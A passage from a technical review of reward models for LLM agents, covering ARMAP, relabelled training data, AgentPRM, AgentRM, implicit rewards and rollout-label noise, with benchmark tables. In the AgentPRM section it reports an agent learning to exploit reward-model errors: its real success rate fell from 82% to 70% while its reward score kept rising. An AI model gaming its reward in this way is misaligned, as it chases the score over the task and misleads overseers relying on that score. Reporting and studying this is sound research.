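| Llama 8B, ScienceWorld unseen | 20.6 | 23.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 24.9 |
| Llama 8B, Game of 24 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Mistral 7B, WebShop | 17.7 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| Mistral 7B, ScienceWorld seen | 18.4 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 24.5 | 30.0 |
| Mistral 7B, ScienceWorld unseen | 17.1 | 19.6 | 19.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| Mistral 7B, Game of 24 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
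| Phi 3.8B, WebShop | 34.7 | 42.4 | 53.3 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Phi 3.8B, ScienceWorld seen | 10.0 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 20.0 | 28.3 |
| Phi 3.8B, ScienceWorld unseen | 7.6 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 24.3 |
| Phi 3.8B, Game of 24 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

The reward model helped weak agents most. Tree search roughly tripled Phi's greedy score on the seen ScienceWorld tasks and raised Mistral's on WebShop from 37.2 to 58.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because weak agents produce more bad runs for the reward model to filter out. On average, ARMAP beat both baselines. Chen and colleagues write that it did so consistently, but Phi with Reflexion scored slightly below its own sampled attempts on both ScienceWorld sets.

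For the strongest agent, best-of-n barely improved on greedy decoding in ScienceWorld (57.3 against 57.2 on the seen tasks). Best-of-n needs attempts that differ, so the agent sampled its actions with some randomness, which lowered its average score by 3.3 points. Choosing among those attempts with the reward model raised the score by 3.4 points, just enough to make up for the loss.

The Game of 24 is an odd test for a learned judge because a few lines of code can check whether an answer uses the four numbers and makes 24. The same code could have measured how many of the 37,885 training pairs were labeled correctly.

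Chen and colleagues also tried ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with about 1,600 new pairs. Best-of-n raised the success rate from 18% to 30% on the standard tasks and from 30% to 45% on the development set. When GPT-4o was the agent, choosing from five attempts raised the rates on the same two sets from 82% to 84% and from 90% to 95%. On AgentClinic, a simulation of medical diagnosis, best-of-n scored 44.33 against 14.02 for greedy decoding. That gain is far larger than on most other tasks, and it's hard to interpret without an account of how the reward model produced it.

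Because the judge is separate from the agent, a developer can change the goal without retraining either. When Chen and colleagues subtracted a price penalty from the reward, the average price of the products that tree search bought in WebShop fell from 97.9 to 69.0 dollars, and the task score fell from 66.8 to 62.4.

The choice of training loss made a larger difference than many of these gains. In ScienceWorld, pairwise training beat yes/no classification partly because classification did so badly. With the 70B agent, best-of-n using the classifier scored lower than a single sampled attempt (47.2 against 53.9 on seen tasks, 43.3 against 50.6 on unseen ones). The jug example suggests a possible reason. If many of the supposed successes are only half-finished, a classifier learns to accept half-finished runs, whereas a pairwise model learns only that they beat worse ones. Chen and colleagues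 attribute the difference to pairwise comparison capturing finer preferences.

### How small the generator can be

Chen and colleagues used a 70B model to generate the data in their main experiments, but they also tried smaller generators. They had four models each produce ScienceWorld data, trained a reward model on each set, and used each reward model to choose among attempts by a Llama 8B agent. The share of the gain below is the improvement over greedy decoding with each generator's data, divided by the improvement with the 70B model's data.

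| Source of the training data | Seen | Share of gain | Unseen | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 29.9 | | 23.8 | |
| Llama 70B | 35.7 | 100% | 28.1 | 100% |
| Phi 3.8B | 34.7 | 83% | 26.9 | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.7 | 66% | 26.5 | 63% |
| Llama 8B | 32.2 | 40% | 24.7 | 21% |

Phi's data raised the score on seen tasks by 4.8 points, compared with 5.8 for the 70B model's data. On unseen tasks, the gains were 3.1 and 4.3 points. If the gains are measured from the average sampled attempt, which is arguably the fairer baseline for best-of-n, Phi's data gives 91% of the 70B model's gain on seen tasks and 84% on unseen tasks.

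The Phi experiment is ARMAP's best evidence that very large models are unnecessary, because no model in it had more than 8 billion parameters. Phi, a 3.8B model, generated the data, a 3B model judged the runs, and an 8B model performed the tasks. Phi is a poor ScienceWorld agent, with a greedy score below 10, but its data still worked, probably because of the relabelling. A run doesn't have to achieve the goal the model first proposed, as long as the model can describe what happened and then alter the run's actions to make it worse.

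The ranking of the small generators is harder to explain. Phi is about half the size of Llama 8B, yet its data kept at least twice as much of the gain. Chen and colleagues take the results as a sign that the method is robust to the choice of generator. That seems fair for Phi and Mistral, but the Llama 8B data added just 0.9 points over greedy decoding on unseen tasks. Some models may be better at following the prompts used to make the data, or the differences may be noise. All four results come from one environment, one agent and one way of using the scores.

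### How much data it takes

Chen and colleagues also trained on a fifth and a twenty-fifth of the ScienceWorld data, or roughly 810 and 160 pairs. They conclude that performance "does not dramatically decrease" and that the method works well in extremely low-resource settings. The results for the weaker agents mostly support this. Phi's best-of-n score on seen tasks fell from 20.0 with all the data to 17.9 with a fifth and 13.9 with a twenty-fifth, still well above its greedy score of 9.5.

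With the 70B agent, the score fell from 57.3 to 52.1 with a fifth of the data and to 50.6 with a twenty-fifth. Both scores are below those of greedy decoding (57.2) and a single sampled attempt (53.9). On the unseen tasks, the scores were 50.0 and 47.7, again below both baselines. A developer with this agent and 810 pairs would have got better results without the reward model. Strong agents may need a more accurate judge because more of their attempts are nearly right and differ less from each other.

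With the 13B version of VILA as the judge's base model, the 70B agent scored 61.2 on the seen tasks, 3.9 points more than with the 3B version. A larger base model was not enough by itself, since the agent scored only 44.3 with LLaVA, another 13B model. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two 13B models to VILA's training on text mixed with images, which is a strange explanation because ScienceWorld consists entirely of text.

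### What the results leave open

ARMAP reports no error bars or repeated training runs for its results with a reward model. For the Game of 24, a score of 19% on 100 puzzles has a standard error of about 4 points based on the number of puzzles alone, so the 70B agent's gap between best-of-n (19%) and tree search (24%) could easily be chance. Differences of one or two points elsewhere in the table deserve similar caution. The general pattern is more reliable because scores rose for all four agents.

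ARMAP also does not show that one reward model can judge several kinds of task. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each environment, and the public weights in Heaplax's *ARMAP-RM-LoRA* are split into four folders, for ALFWorld, the Game of 24, ScienceWorld and WebShop. For WebShop, they used a slightly earlier version of the model with best-of-n than with the other two methods. They also set Reflexion's score threshold separately for each task and agent. If they chose these settings by looking at benchmark scores, they relied slightly on the benchmark's labels.

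People also contributed through the prompts. One sample task in the ScienceWorld prompt is to find a living thing, focus on it and move it to the red box in the bathroom. One evaluation task is to find a non-living thing, focus on it and move it to the orange box in the living room. The prompt therefore gave the generator the form of the test tasks in advance. A developer who moves to new software can write such examples in about an hour, but only if they know what users will ask for.

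### Two ways a label goes wrong

The rewritten instruction can include something the agent didn't do, as with the jug that never moved. The ScienceWorld prompts make this mistake more likely. One has the model restore the task description from a transcript, another has it elaborate on the description by adding details, and neither has it check whether the agent finished the task. If the description includes more than the agent did, the supposed success is a failure, though the reward model still learns the right order from the pair when the altered run is worse.

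The altered run can also still succeed. If the model had switched to another pair of 4-ohm, 6-watt speakers for under 50 dollars, both runs would have fulfilled the instruction, and training would have lowered the score of a good run. The same happens if the model changes an early action, such as opening the wrong product, and the agent later recovers by going back. ARMAP prompts the model to produce a new run that does not meet all the requirements, but Chen and colleagues describe no check for this.

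Making instructions more specific reduces one kind of labeling error but increases another. Thousands of products satisfy "buy blue shoes", so an altered run could easily satisfy it too. An instruction with six conditions is much harder to satisfy by accident, but any of the six could be false of the original run. Even a correctly labeled failure may be of little use for training if it is as absurd as connecting a painting to a kitchen, and later research found that made-up failures differ from real ones.

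ARMAP measured neither error rate. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) measured the first on relabelled runs from WebArena. A program discarded runs with serious flaws or nothing worth keeping. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new instruction from a list of what the observations showed, and rated its confidence that the run fulfilled that instruction. Qwen2.5 72B checked the instruction against the run. If either model's confidence was too low, GPT-4o-mini tried again, with up to three attempts in total.

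Three annotators judged samples of the results. Without a confidence filter, 15.0% of the new instructions did not fit their runs. This fell to 5.9% when only GPT-4o-mini's confidence was used as a filter, and to 2.9% when both models were used. The last two figures correspond to about 10 errors in 169 examples and 4 in 137, so the second model plausibly helps, but the evidence rests on few cases. In the sample, 38.7% of the examples that the filter rejected were fine. Processing 3,000 failed runs cost $2.98, and 71.5% of them passed the filter.

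Ding used the data to fine-tune agents, not reward models. A 7B agent trained only on successful runs solved 17.8% of held-out WebArena tasks. Adding relabelled failures raised this to 26.5% with the confidence filter and 22.3% without it. Bad labels therefore lowered the success rate by about four points, but adding relabelled data with 15% errors still improved the agent.

The training also used pairs with the same run but different instructions, in which the new instruction was preferred to the one the agent had failed to carry out. A reward model could also learn from such pairs. They would avoid the problem of altered runs that accidentally succeed, as long as the agent had really failed the original task.

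Relabelling also makes a lenient judge less harmful. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of successful runs and rejects 42% of failed ones, as Gemini 2.0 did. If the agent succeeds on 22% of tasks, 68% of the runs the judge accepts will be failures. If a model first rewrites the instructions so that 85% of them match their runs, as Ding found without the confidence filter, only about 10% of the accepted runs will be wrong. This calculation is optimistic because the judge may make the same mistakes as the model that rewrote the instructions.

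### OS-Genesis and NNetNav

Two slightly earlier systems also explore first and write the tasks afterwards, but they use the data to train agents. Both use a prompted model to judge the runs, whereas ARMAP trains its judge.

*OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) first used a program to click, type and scroll through Android apps and websites. GPT-4o described each action from the screens before and after it, for example as opening a dropdown menu. It then suggested a larger task that the step might belong to, such as changing the app's settings, and attempted that task from start to finish. The task is based on something the software can do, but the attempt can still fail, so relabelling does not guarantee that the label is correct.

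GPT-4o also judged these attempts. It saw a description of every step and the last three screenshots, and scored each run from 1 to 5 for completeness and coherence. Sun and colleagues kept low-scoring runs but sampled runs for training in proportion to their scores, so a run with a 5 came up five times as often as a run with a 1. They reasoned that even an incomplete run contains useful steps. In their comparison, keeping only complete runs helped slightly on whole tasks but hurt performance on single steps.

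A 7B agent trained on 1,000 of these runs succeeded on 17.41% of tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark. It succeeded on 9.82% when trained instead on 1,500 runs of tasks that GPT-4o had invented from example tasks and the apps' opening screens. Sun and colleagues used no human labels, but they depended on GPT-4o to write the tasks, carry them out and judge the results. They say the open models of the time could not follow instructions and explore well enough to replace it.

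For its main dataset, *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 3.1 70B instead of such a commercial model to explore 20 websites in the role of different users. Every four actions, the same model wrote an instruction that would explain the run so far, then judged whether the run fulfilled it. If it did, the system saved the run with its instruction and continued, up to 40 actions; otherwise, the exploration ended. The idea is that a long, sensible task consists of shorter sensible tasks, so a run that makes no sense after eight actions is unlikely to make sense after twenty. On WebArena, this check ended more than 60% of explorations within 16 actions.

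Exploration often includes detours, so the model then chose a new action for every page in each saved run, based on the instruction. This makes better examples for an agent to imitate, but it would be a problem for training a reward model because the observations still come from the original actions and may not match the new ones.

This produced more than 10,000 examples. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the examples from WebArena's sites raised its success rate there from 1.0% to 16.3%. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the generator, Murty and colleagues compared exploring first with writing the instructions first, using the same judge to filter both. Exploring first gave 7.2% on WebArena, compared with 4.2% for writing the instructions first.

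Llama 8B also generated, labeled and filtered its own training data. It produced 302 usable examples from 200 explorations on each of five sites, and training on them raised its success rate from 1.0% to 5.3%. All of the improvement came from the shopping and map sites, and its success rate on the other three stayed at zero. A small model can therefore supply its own data to some extent, but perhaps only where it can already do something useful.

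Like ARMAP's reward models, NNetNav's agents depended on training data from the environment where they would be used. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites, the agent trained on live sites succeeded 35.2% of the time, compared with 28.1% for the one trained on WebArena's sites. On WebArena, the agent trained on live sites succeeded 9.5% of the time, compared with 16.3% for the one trained on WebArena's sites.

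## 2025: step labels from repeated attempts

ARMAP labels whole runs, so a failed run in its data does not show which action caused the failure. Two other systems from February 2025, AgentPRM and AgentRM, trained reward models that score single steps. An agent played the tasks many times, and a program recorded how often it succeeded after each step, so neither system needed a person or a judge to label the steps.

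### The rollout label

Take an agent that is shopping for sneakers and has just opened a product page. If the developer saves the state of the shop at this point, the agent can play the task to its end from there K times, with enough randomness in its choices that the attempts differ. The mean result is the rollout label of the state:

V(s) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

where each r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The label estimates this agent's chance of success from this state.

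If three of K = 4 rollouts succeed, the label is 0.75. Its standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 4), or about 0.22, so the true chance of success could easily be 50% or 95%. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 75 rollouts. If all four rollouts fail, the label and its calculated error are both 0. This is misleading, because an agent with a 50% chance of success still fails four times in a row about 6% of the time.

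*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of label for mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight endings from each step of a solution, and a program compared their final answers with the known one. The soft label is the share of correct endings, as in the formula above. The hard label is 1 if any ending is correct and 0 otherwise. Hard labels based on four endings from a 70-billion-parameter model matched the researchers' hand labels on 86% of 160 steps.

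More endings made the hard labels worse, because one successful ending is enough for a hard label of 1. A step with a 20% chance of success gets that label 59% of the time with four endings and 97% of the time with sixteen. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as the number of endings grew, but reward models trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well.

Best-of-256 selection solved 44.5% of 500 competition problems with a reward model trained on hard labels, compared with 40.4% with one trained only on final answers. In another comparison, training on rollout labels worked better than training on the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to the rollout dataset being four times as large, and to the human labels covering solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models tested.

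### What it costs to label 20 steps

A rollout in mathematics only requires generating more text, but an agent's rollout also needs a working copy of the shop. In a 20-step run, the final outcome labels the last action, so only the states after the first 19 actions need rollouts. Running four from each state (K = 4) takes 76 rollouts. If every rollout also ends at step 20, the agent takes 4 × (19 + 18 + … + 1) = 760 extra actions to label the run. With K = 16, it takes 3,040.

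If the software cannot save its state, the developer has to replay the earlier actions before each rollout. This adds another 760 actions at K = 4 and works only if the software responds the same way every time.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, for mathematics, collecting rollout labels and training on them takes 38.8 times as much computation as training a reward model on outcomes alone.

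### AgentPRM: rollouts, reward model, agent, repeat

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, applied the idea to the household chores of ALFWorld. A process reward model, or PRM, is a reward model that scores steps. AgentPRM repeats three stages:

1. The agent plays 10,000 games, with several attempts at the same task. A program finds all the runs that took the same action a in the same state s and averages their final results, counting late successes slightly less. This average, Q̂(s, a), is the label of the action.
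2. A 3-billion-parameter reward model Q learns to predict the labels. The loss is −Q̂ log Q − (1 − Q̂) log(1 − Q), the yes/no loss with fractions allowed as labels. For a label of 0.75, it is lowest when the model outputs 0.75.
3. The agent proposes different actions for the same state, the reward model ranks them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A penalty keeps the agent close to its previous version, because the reward model learned from that version's runs and becomes unreliable far from them.

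The new agent then plays another 10,000 games, so the labels stay current, which Christiano and colleagues had found necessary with human comparisons.

AgentPRM starts every run from the beginning instead of restoring a saved state, so it gets several results for a state only when several runs pass through it. Choudhury notes that few states come up more than once. Most labels therefore probably rest on a single run, and the reward model has to average over similar states as it learns.

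The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, already trained on example runs. The table gives its success rate on 134 ALFWorld tasks unlike those in training. In the right-hand column, the agent proposes 16 actions at every turn and takes the one with the highest score, whereas best-of-n in earlier sections picks among finished runs.

| Agent | Acting alone | Best of 16 actions per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Before AgentPRM | 64.9% | 67.9% |
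| After one iteration | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After two | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After three | 88.1% | 91.0% |

With the same prompt, GPT-4o solved 65.7% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 76.1%. Neither had trained on ALFWorld, so the comparison mostly shows how much training in that environment helps. Before AgentPRM started, the small agent had solved only one task fewer than GPT-4o. Its later gain of 23 points is better evidence that the rollout labels help, although the last iteration added only three of the 134 tasks.

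Choudhury also varied the number of proposed actions from 1 to 32. More proposals helped the agent from the first iteration much more than the later agents, which improved little. The later agents had less room to improve, and Choudhury suspects that picking from more actions exploits mistakes in the reward model.

The agent also learned to exploit such mistakes during training. With a reward model fitted to 10,000 rollouts, its success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, from 82% to 70%, while the reward model's score kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect this by training several reward models on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose together, so only the environment's own check of success revealed the problem.

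Pairwise training clearly worked better in ARMAP but made little difference here. A pair needs two actions from the same state, so the pairwise version had less data, which may have cancelled out its advantage. The number of rollouts behind the main results is unclear. Choudhury reports 10,000 per iteration in the main setup but 70,000 in a later comparison with the same success rates.

### InversePRM: demonstrations in place of outcomes

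AgentPRM requires a record of whether each run succeeded. InversePRM, the second method in Choudhury's paper, uses expert demonstrations instead. It learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's.

The classifier does not score an action directly. It looks at the difference

Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state, a′ is what the current agent would do there, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If Q is the expected future reward, this difference is the reward for the single step. Training raises it for expert steps and lowers it for the agent's. The resulting Q then guides the agent exactly as in AgentPRM.

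With 10,000 demonstrations, the InversePRM agent reached 82.8% after one iteration and 86.6% after two. Imitating the same demonstrations directly gave only 63.4%. Choudhury's explanation is that an imitating agent cannot recover once it leaves the expert's path, whereas InversePRM lets the agent practise. AgentPRM reached only 73.9% after one iteration, but after two it was within a single task of InversePRM.

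The demonstrations came from LEAP, an 8B agent that Choudhury had helped develop earlier and that solved 91.0% of the tasks. LEAP had learned from GPT-4o's feedback, so InversePRM avoids outcome labels but still depends indirectly on a frontier model. It also treats every step the agent takes as a bad example, even in successful runs, which should become more of a problem as the agent approaches the expert. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes *StepAgent*, a 2024 system that infers step rewards from demonstrations in a similar way. The survey suggests using recordings of people working with tools or websites as demonstrations, but these would require human work.

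### Implicit rewards: step scores from outcome labels

Yuan and colleagues proposed a way to get step scores without any step labels. They train a language model π on outcome labels, but define its score for a complete solution y as

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to the text, π_ref(y) is the probability from a frozen reference model, usually the model before this training, and β is a constant. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step. For an agent, the score of action a in state s is

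β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )

With β = 0.05, an action whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 during training scores about +0.035, and one whose probability fell from 0.2 to 0.1 scores about −0.035. These rewards are implicit because no label referred to an individual step.

Yuan and colleagues proved that the sum of these scores up to a given step is a kind of average of r over all the ways the reference model could finish the solution. This average lies between the mean and the maximum of r, which correspond to the soft and hard rollout labels. But r is the model's own score for a finished solution, so the formula would hold even if the model had learned to score solutions badly.

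In mathematics, the method beat the researchers' own version of Math-Shepherd with less than 1/38 as much training data. The method used 33,000 problems with eight solutions for each. Adding rollout labels to the training did not improve the results further.

### AgentRM: three reward models on the same tasks

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this result also holds for agents. It compared an explicit reward model trained on rollout labels, an implicit reward model and a prompted judge, all using Llama 3 8B.

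To collect labels, they first needed an agent that could do the tasks reasonably well, so they fine-tuned one on 3,138 expert runs from WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. For the explicit model, this agent explored each further task by tree search. Starting from the first page, the search program repeatedly moved to the next state with the highest value of

V(s) + c √( log N(parent) / (1 + N(s)) )

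where V is the average result so far, N counts visits, and c = 0.5. The first term favours promising states and the second favours neglected ones. When the program reached the edge of the tree, the agent proposed five actions, finished the task once from each, and the program updated the averages along the path. After 40 rounds, Xia and colleagues dropped states with fewer than three visits and trained the reward model to predict V for the rest.

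The implicit model learned from 16 complete runs per task. The judge had no training and simply picked the best of several runs.

The test agent was Llama 3 8B without the fine-tuning. Each reward model picked from five of the agent's runs. The scores mostly measure the percentage of a task completed. Only the first three environments appeared in the reward models' training.

| Environment | Greedy, one run | Explicit | Implicit | Judge |
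|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.8 | 62.4 | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| ALFWorld | 51.1 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 59.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 48.5 | 50.1 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Jericho (text games) | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| PDDL (planning games) | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| ToolQuery | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| ToolOperation | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 |
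| All tasks | 52.7 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 52.1 |

The explicit model performed best overall, and beam search with the same model raised the average to 63.3. On the six unseen environments, weighted by their number of tasks, the explicit model averaged about 61, the implicit model and the judge both about 53, and greedy decoding about 51. The implicit model's overall lead over the judge therefore came entirely from the environments it had trained on. Without BabyAI, which Xia and colleagues say resembles ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the explicit model's gain over greedy decoding on unseen tasks falls from about 10 points to 5.

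The amount of data may partly explain why rollout labels won here after losing in mathematics. Tree search could use up to 200 rollouts per task (40 rounds with five new actions each), compared with 16 runs for the implicit model. The implicit model also did much better when it judged the fine-tuned agent on familiar environments. It matched the explicit model on ALFWorld at 94.8%, but trailed it on WebShop (66.4 to 71.0) and ScienceWorld (70.6 to 76.1).

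Xia and colleagues also checked the step scores directly, using the subgoals that come with the unseen environments to measure each run's progress. When two states clearly differed in progress, the explicit model ranked them correctly 94.7% of the time in Maze and 77.0% in BabyAI, but only 57.9% in ToolOperation, where guessing would give 50%. The prompted judge did better than the explicit model in PDDL and ToolQuery.

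When Xia and colleagues removed both the observations and the agent's reasoning from the reward model's input, the average fell only from 61.5 to 58.3. The model could apparently score most runs from the list of actions alone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a judge that checks the agent's work. In Maze, though, the score fell from 80 to 44.

### Why the reward model carried over better than the agent

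Xia and colleagues first fine-tuned an agent on one environment, and it improved there but got worse on others. When they instead trained a reward model on one environment and used it to pick from five runs of an unchanged agent, results improved on most of the other environments too.

They suggest that fine-tuning an agent ties it to the action sequences it has seen, while a reward model learns something more general about progress. The setup probably also helps, because the most harm a bad reward model can do is pick the worst of five runs by an agent that still works, whereas fine-tuning can damage the agent.

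The results of a test with reworded commands are consistent with both explanations. Xia and colleagues made small changes to ALFWorld, such as replacing "go to" with "move to", and in one variant retrained the agents without any ALFWorld data. The average success rate of AgentGym, an agent fine-tuned on ALFWorld and other environments, fell from 61.9% to 36.3%. The success rate with AgentRM fell only from 54.5% to 52.4%, but the agent it guided had never trained on the original commands.

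The reward model also helped agents other than the one that had produced its data:

| Agent | Greedy | Best of five with AgentRM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.1 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.4 | 74.9 |

The 70B agent gained the most, so an 8B agent's attempts can supply useful labels for a much larger one. ARMAP had used a small model's data to guide an 8B agent, but here the guided agent is almost nine times the size of the model that produced the data. The reward model does not reliably help on every task, though. On ToolQuery, the 14B agent's score fell from 80.0 to 48.3. Either its sampled runs were much worse than its greedy ones or the reward model chose badly, and we can't tell which without the average score of the sampled runs.

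### What rollout labels assume

Rollout labels score each step by the outcomes of the attempts that include it, so they require a trusted way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. In all these experiments, that was a known answer or a simulator's own check. A developer without such a check still has the problem that ARMAP was meant to solve.

The method also needs a way to try again from the same point. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent cannot undo sending an email or deleting a file. Developers can copy a simulated shop as often as they like, but they usually can't copy a customer's account.

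Finally, the agent has to succeed sometimes. If its chance of success from a state is 2%, eight rollouts all fail 85% of the time, and the state then gets the same label as one from which the agent can never succeed. This is one reason Xia and colleagues started with expert runs. Choudhury reduced the problem by starting half of the agent's training from states an expert had visited, which raised success after the first iteration from 73.9% to 82%. Prompting the agent to explore different strategies during training raised success to 84% without an expert.

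Even when the agent succeeds, the label measures what that agent can do from a given state, which is not quite the same as whether the last step was good. Studies since September 2025 have measured the resulting errors.

### Getting by with fewer rollouts

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a separate system from Choudhury's of the same name, used only complete runs from the start of the task. It labelled each step with a mixture of the run's outcome and the reward model's own scores for the steps between that step and the end, which is called temporal-difference learning. If we ignore discounting, the paper's settings make the label for a step five steps before the end 77% outcome and 23% model scores. Those scores draw on many other runs, so they partly replace the missing rollouts. A second term in the loss trains the model to predict the change in score from one step to the next.

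The researchers compared 16 complete runs per task with one run and 16 rollouts from each of its steps. The rollouts used 1.9 times as many tokens in WebShop and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI. The labels from complete runs also gave better results. With the widest beam search, their success rate in WebShop was 76.0%, compared with 70.5% for the rollout labels.

The saving should grow with run length, because each additional step needs its own rollouts. By the same arithmetic as before, it would be nearly tenfold for 20-step runs. The gain in quality is less certain, because Xi and colleagues used hard labels with 16 rollouts, which together mark almost any recoverable state as good.

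The agents and reward models in that comparison were small. A 3B agent trained on example runs scored 46.0% in WebShop before the search. Even with 0.5B models, the same search reached 62.5%.

Other methods find repeated attempts in data that reinforcement learning already collects. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), the agent attempts each task several times, and a program looks for states that several attempts share. If the agent reaches the same page of search results in five attempts and clicks on different products, the outcomes show which click was better. *RewardFlow* (2026) also computes rewards for actions from observed state changes and final outcomes, without training a separate scorer.

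Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, also use shared states to estimate the value of the states that lead to them. Suppose one attempt goes from the search results to a product page and fails, while another reaches the same product page through a menu and succeeds. Averaging the outcomes at each state gives the search results a value of 0, because only the failed attempt passed through them. Ren and colleagues first value the product page at 0.5 and then pass this value back, so the search results also get about 0.5. They do this by solving linear equations for all the states at once. With a 1.5B agent, the method beat the best earlier method on ALFWorld by 5.59 points. It uses the values directly to train the agent and does not produce a reward model that a developer could use later.

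This approach depends on states coming up more than once. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that states rarely recur in open-ended language tasks such as conversations. After each round of attempts, their system, iStar, pairs successful runs with failed ones, trains an implicit reward model on the pairs, and uses the model's step scores in the agent's next update. On WebShop, a 7B agent trained this way had a success rate of 86.5%, compared with 77.4% for the same training on outcomes alone. The method that compares shared states reached 84.1%, and the gap between it and iStar is well within the variation between training runs.

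The implicit reward model in iStar always scores runs similar to those it was just trained on, whereas the one in AgentRM had to score a different agent's runs on unfamiliar tasks. This may explain why implicit rewards worked much better in iStar.

Oh and colleagues score actions without training a reward model. They take an agent already trained with reinforcement learning and compare the probability it gives each action with the probability an earlier version of the same model gives it. The formula is the same log-ratio as before, but they interpret it differently. In mathematics, the text so far fully determines the next state. When an agent deals with a customer or website that can respond in several ways, the log-ratio no longer equals the reward. Oh and colleagues prove that it still equals the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the agent's average choice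 in that state. The proof assumes that reinforcement learning has found the best possible agent, which nobody can check for a published model.

Oh and colleagues used this score to pick one of eight runs on four benchmarks of shopping, tool use and customer service. The average success rate of a 4B agent rose from 33.1% for a random pick to 38.8%, and that of a 9B agent from 54.7% to 62.1%. Trained reward models with 7 to 14 billion parameters barely improved on a random pick. The researchers chose how to combine the scores of individual words separately for each task, which may inflate the results, although they report that one fixed rule also beat the alternatives.

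The method takes almost no extra work if both versions of the model are public, but companies seldom release the version from just before reinforcement learning. Oh and colleagues mostly had to use an earlier base model instead. In a controlled test on a box-pushing puzzle, the method picked a successful run every time there was one when it used the correct earlier version, but beat random selection by only 4.1 points when it used the base model.

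## September 2025 to May 2026: errors in rollout labels, and labels without outcomes

From September 2025, several groups measured how far rollout labels differ from human judgments of the same steps, and tried to correct the labels. Nearly all their tests used mathematics, where people can usually agree on whether a step is right.

### Noise and bias

Let p be the agent's true chance of success after a step, and let c be 1 if the step was right and 0 if it was wrong. The expected squared error of a soft label from K rollouts is

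p(1 − p)/K + (p − c)²

The first term is sampling noise, which shrinks as K grows. The second is bias, which doesn't depend on K. Suppose a step is wrong, but the agent recovers from it 60% of the time. With 4 rollouts, the error is 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42. With 16 it is 0.375, and no number of rollouts brings it below 0.36. Hard labels do even worse here, because with eight rollouts they would mark the wrong step as right 99.9% of the time.

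Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give an example of each direction of bias. One problem is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution divides by 3 and 7, then treats the remaining 481 as prime, which gives 484. But 481 is 13 × 37, so the correct answer is 40. A strong model that continues from this step may try more divisors, correct the mistake and reach 40, which raises the label of the wrong step. A reward model trained on rollout labels gave the step 88.9 out of 100.

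The other problem is to subtract 212 from 2121 in base 3. The solution correctly converts 212 to 23 in base 10, but the same reward model gave this step only 40.3. The solution still has to subtract 23 from 70 and convert 47 back to base 3, and a weak model can easily make a mistake there. Its failures lower the label of a correct step. If the weak model finishes correctly 20% of the time, more rollouts only bring the soft label closer to 0.2.

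Whether this counts as an error depends on what the score is for. Xie and colleagues treat correctness as a property of the step itself, regardless of which agent continues from it. Xi and colleagues, who trained reward models for shopping and game agents, argue that agent actions are not clearly correct or incorrect in this way, because an agent that clicks the wrong button can go back. For a tree search with the same agent, the chance of recovery is the right thing to measure. The bias matters more when the reward model scores a different agent, or when training rewards an agent for mistakes that it is good at repairing.

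### Larger labelling models did not help

Xie and colleagues compared hard rollout labels with the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues. They produced the rollouts with seven open models from the Qwen2.5 family. The right-hand column shows the labels after filtering with a 7-billion-parameter judge, as described below.

| Model that ran the rollouts | Agreement with human labels | After filtering |
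|---|---|---|
| Math 1.5B, base | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| Math 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 66.5% | 69.1% |
| Math 7B, base | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Math 7B, instruction-tuned | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| General 7B | 61.0% | 68.2% |
| General 14B | 61.0% | 67.8% |
| General 32B | 63.1% | 66.7% |

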